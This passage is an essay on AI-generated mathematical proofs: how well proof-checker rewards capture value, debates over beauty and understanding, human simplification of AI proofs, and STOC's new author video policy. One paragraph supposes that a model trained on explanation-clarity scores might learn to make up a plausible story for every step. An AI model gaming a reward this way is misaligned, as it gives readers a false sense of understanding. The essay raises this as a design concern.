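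The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess. Unlike the rules of chess, which define winning, Lean's rules define only what makes a proof valid. The physicist Gambhir (2026), in *Why are we even doing all this?*, mocked the October release as a list of "highly obscure barely-readable facts" and cited Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book. A program could build a similar library of proofs by writing out every possible text and keeping those that Lean accepts. Given unlimited time, it would prove every theorem that Lean's rules allow, and nearly all of them would be as dull as 417 + 268 = 685.

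OpenAI's results are much better than that because its model worked on problems that mathematicians had already posed. Much of the taste in the collection therefore comes from those mathematicians.

### Why a proof used to be evidence of understanding

Soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration against using open problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao published on his blog, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anybody who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until it was fit for a textbook. Tao said in August that engineers and physicists learn from those textbooks rather than from the latest journals (Simons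 Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026)).

This is Goodhart's law in its causal form. People had to understand a problem to solve it, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. When a model produces the solution, nobody needs to have learned anything, so the solution no longer shows that anyone understands the problem.

William Thurston made a similar distinction in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), where he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of their subject. He later put it more bluntly, in a passage Bessis quotes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026): "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

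Thurston's best evidence was his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several striking theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and some advised students to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought the field still had good problems. But his papers were hard to follow, and his colleagues wanted to understand the subject for themselves more than they wanted finished answers. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining the background and sharing his way of thinking, and many others went on to prove theorems there. Two fields are a small sample and may have differed in other ways. But the foliation theorems were true and their proofs were valid, which is all a proof checker tests, and they still seem to have driven people away.

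Henry Cohn gives a happier example in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He had tried for years to find the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions before Maryna Viazovska did it in 2016. He was glad, because her solution opened up work he could contribute to. Within about a week, Viazovska, Cohn and three others had used her idea to settle the problem in 24 dimensions.

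Cohn finds AI solutions "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated", even when they are correct and contain important new ideas. Tao was harsher on the podcast Hard Fork in late November 2026. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) reports him saying that AI companies treat proofs as an unwanted by-product of training and do "some minimal cleanup" before releasing them. The resulting papers may solve an open problem, but they often suggest no new directions, cite earlier work carelessly and are unpleasant to read. Tao also said the models produce answers without understanding and can't explain their proofs.

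That last claim seems too strong. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and finds them useful, though they need a lot of supervision. Bad exposition may be partly a matter of priorities, as Altman said of GPT-5.2's prose. The companies could also publish more of what they have. OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its October proofs, details that might have helped readers see where the ideas came from.

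### What else makes mathematics good

The best-known argument for beauty in mathematics comes from the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that "there is no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics". Hardy valued proofs that were surprising, inevitable and economical, and disliked long ones that work through one case after another. He also wanted theorems to be serious, meaning that they connect many mathematical ideas.

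One of Hardy's examples of an unserious theorem is that, apart from trivial cases, only two four-digit numbers are multiples of their own reversals: 8712, which is 4 times 2178, and 9801, which is 9 times 1089. A computer can prove this by trying all 9,000 possibilities. Hardy thought the fact would suit a puzzle column but held little interest for a mathematician. His example of a serious theorem was Euclid's, that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, no prime on the list divides the result, so there must be another prime. Lean accepts proofs of both theorems, and a reward of 1 point per proof would score them equally.

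In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao listed about twenty ways for mathematics to be good, including insight, exposition, vision, beauty and usefulness as well as solving problems. He illustrated them with Szemerédi's theorem, which Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975. It says that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Hillel Furstenberg and Timothy Gowers later found completely different proofs, which a company that rewarded only newly solved problems would not have rewarded. But ideas from all this work helped Tao and Ben Green show in 2004 that the primes also contain such sequences.

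Tao also warned in the 2007 essay that a field could decline by pursuing some of these qualities at the expense of others. He was writing about human mathematics, and one of his examples was a field that mostly solves unrelated problems by ad hoc methods. Critics said something similar about OpenAI's October release.

A good definition can matter as much as a good proof. David Bessis considers a theorem about objects called Garside categories his second-best result, yet he calls it "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. A proof checker can reject a definition that makes no sense, but it accepts a pointless definition as readily as a brilliant one. The difficulty of a proof isn't a reliable measure of a definition's value either, since the best definitions often make proofs easier.

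### Do mathematicians agree about beauty?

If mathematicians agreed on which proofs are beautiful, a company could add their judgement to the reward. For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, usefulness and precision. Beauty was almost entirely unrelated to simplicity. Hardy's taste for economy may therefore not be typical, and a company shouldn't expect to get beautiful proofs by rewarding simplicity.

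Each person in that study chose a different proof, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed about the same one. Inglis and Aberdein tested this in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016) by having mathematicians all rate a single proof. The mathematicians disagreed widely on all four dimensions.

Pairwise comparison gave a more encouraging result. In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (2024), Rentuya Sa, Lara Alcock, Inglis and Fenner Tanswell asked British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates to choose the more beautiful of two pieces of mathematics, and found agreement within and between the groups.

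Both findings can be true. When people rate only one proof, their ratings vary partly because one person's 4 out of 5 is another's 3, even if they would rank several proofs in the same order. Comparisons avoid this problem. A ranking built from comparisons also combines many choices, so it can be dependable even if individual judges are noisy, as with the panel that tasted plant-based food.

Mathematicians might also agree that a proof is beautiful because of its reputation. In a 2020 experiment, Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements of a proof tend to move towards other people's. Kant wouldn't count a borrowed verdict as a judgement of beauty. Comparing new, anonymous AI proofs would test agreement better than comparing famous results, because the new proofs would have no reputation to influence the judges.

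Even people with little mathematical training seem to share some of these responses. In *Intuitions about mathematical beauty*, Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger (2019) asked laypeople how similar each of four simple arguments was to four pieces of piano music or, in a second study, four landscape paintings. People agreed about the pairings more than chance would predict, especially for the paintings and among those with more mathematical education. In a third study, people rated the arguments and artworks on nine qualities. Arguments and artworks seemed more alike when they had similar ratings for elegance, profundity and clarity. This is evidence that laypeople see aesthetic qualities in mathematics, but the studies used only four simple arguments, so they don't show whether laypeople would recognise a beautiful research paper.

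### The value of a theorem nobody enjoys

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He rejects leaving problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem.

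The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of what a bare fact can be worth. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x (for any x of at least 2,657) differs from a standard estimate by less than

√x × log x / 8π,

where log is the natural logarithm. For x = 10³⁰, the estimate is about 1.5 × 10²⁸, and the formula limits the error to about 2.7 × 10¹⁵, or two parts in ten trillion. Now that the hypothesis is a theorem, anybody can rely on this limit without reading the proof. The same goes for every other result that began by assuming the hypothesis.

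People can also improve a proof after an AI produces it. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The number of steps now grows as n^1.9992 instead of n². For a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the work even if each step took as long as before. The result matters because computer scientists had assumed that no such improvement was possible, and had relied on this to argue that many other problems were hard. They now need to understand why the method works to see which of those problems it makes easier.

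Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did similar work in November on the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Both cases show that experts can turn a machine's proof into something other people can use.

It is less clear that they can do so for hundreds of proofs at a time. If two experts needed a month for each of OpenAI's 722 papers, the work would take about 120 person-years. Cohn adds that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one. Simplification also has limits. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer that four colours are enough for any map. By 1997 other mathematicians had cut the number of special configurations in the proof from well over a thousand to 633, but checking them still required a computer.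 Thurston thought that people were uneasy about Appel and Haken's proof because they wanted one they could understand, and that doubts about its truth had little to do with their unease.

### Can an explanation have a score?

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, wants universities to give people credit for what he calls motivated explanations. In a proof, definitions come first and every statement has to be true. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after showing the problem it solves, and may start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Lean is a program that checks proofs, and Sanderson (2026) says in *If math is more than proof* that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations". But he thinks people can judge them well enough in practice by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from.

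That test is very close to a rubric. If an explanation introduces 12 ideas and readers can see where 9 of them came from, it scores 0.75. A company could train a model on such scores, though the model might learn to make up a plausible story for every step. Sanderson wouldn't necessarily mind an invented story, since he likes accounts of how someone could have discovered an idea. But these stories could make readers feel they had understood when they hadn't.

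Researchers could check whether an explanation conveys understanding by testing its readers. Suppose 60 graduate students read an AI proof and another 60 read a motivated explanation of it, then all of them try a related problem that needs the same main idea. If 15 of the first group and 30 of the second solve it, the explanation has probably taught its readers something. Lean could mark the answers, so a proof checker could help measure understanding. The writer of the explanation must not see the related problem, or the explanation could give away the solution. For the most advanced theorems, there may not be 120 suitable readers in the world. A company could use weaker AI models as readers instead, which would be cheap enough for a reward signal, but an explanation that helps a model may not help a person.

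### Authors who have to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the worry that people can use AI to solve important open problems without knowing why anyone cares about them. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions, and all submissions are public and include the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

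Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to help prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. A correct solution to an important problem could be rejected because its authors can't explain it.

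The video is itself a proxy. An author could memorize a script that a model wrote. One of the committee's main fears was speakers who can't answer basic questions, but viewers can't question the speaker in a recording. Even an honest video measures only how well the authors understand the proof, and they might understand an ugly proof perfectly.

Live interviews would be harder to fake but take more organising. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and lists 1,665 for 2027. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. Interviews of the same length with two members at each would take twice as much of their time. The committee calls its rules experiments and will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027. It could learn a lot by interviewing a random sample of authors and checking whether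 those with good videos can also answer questions.
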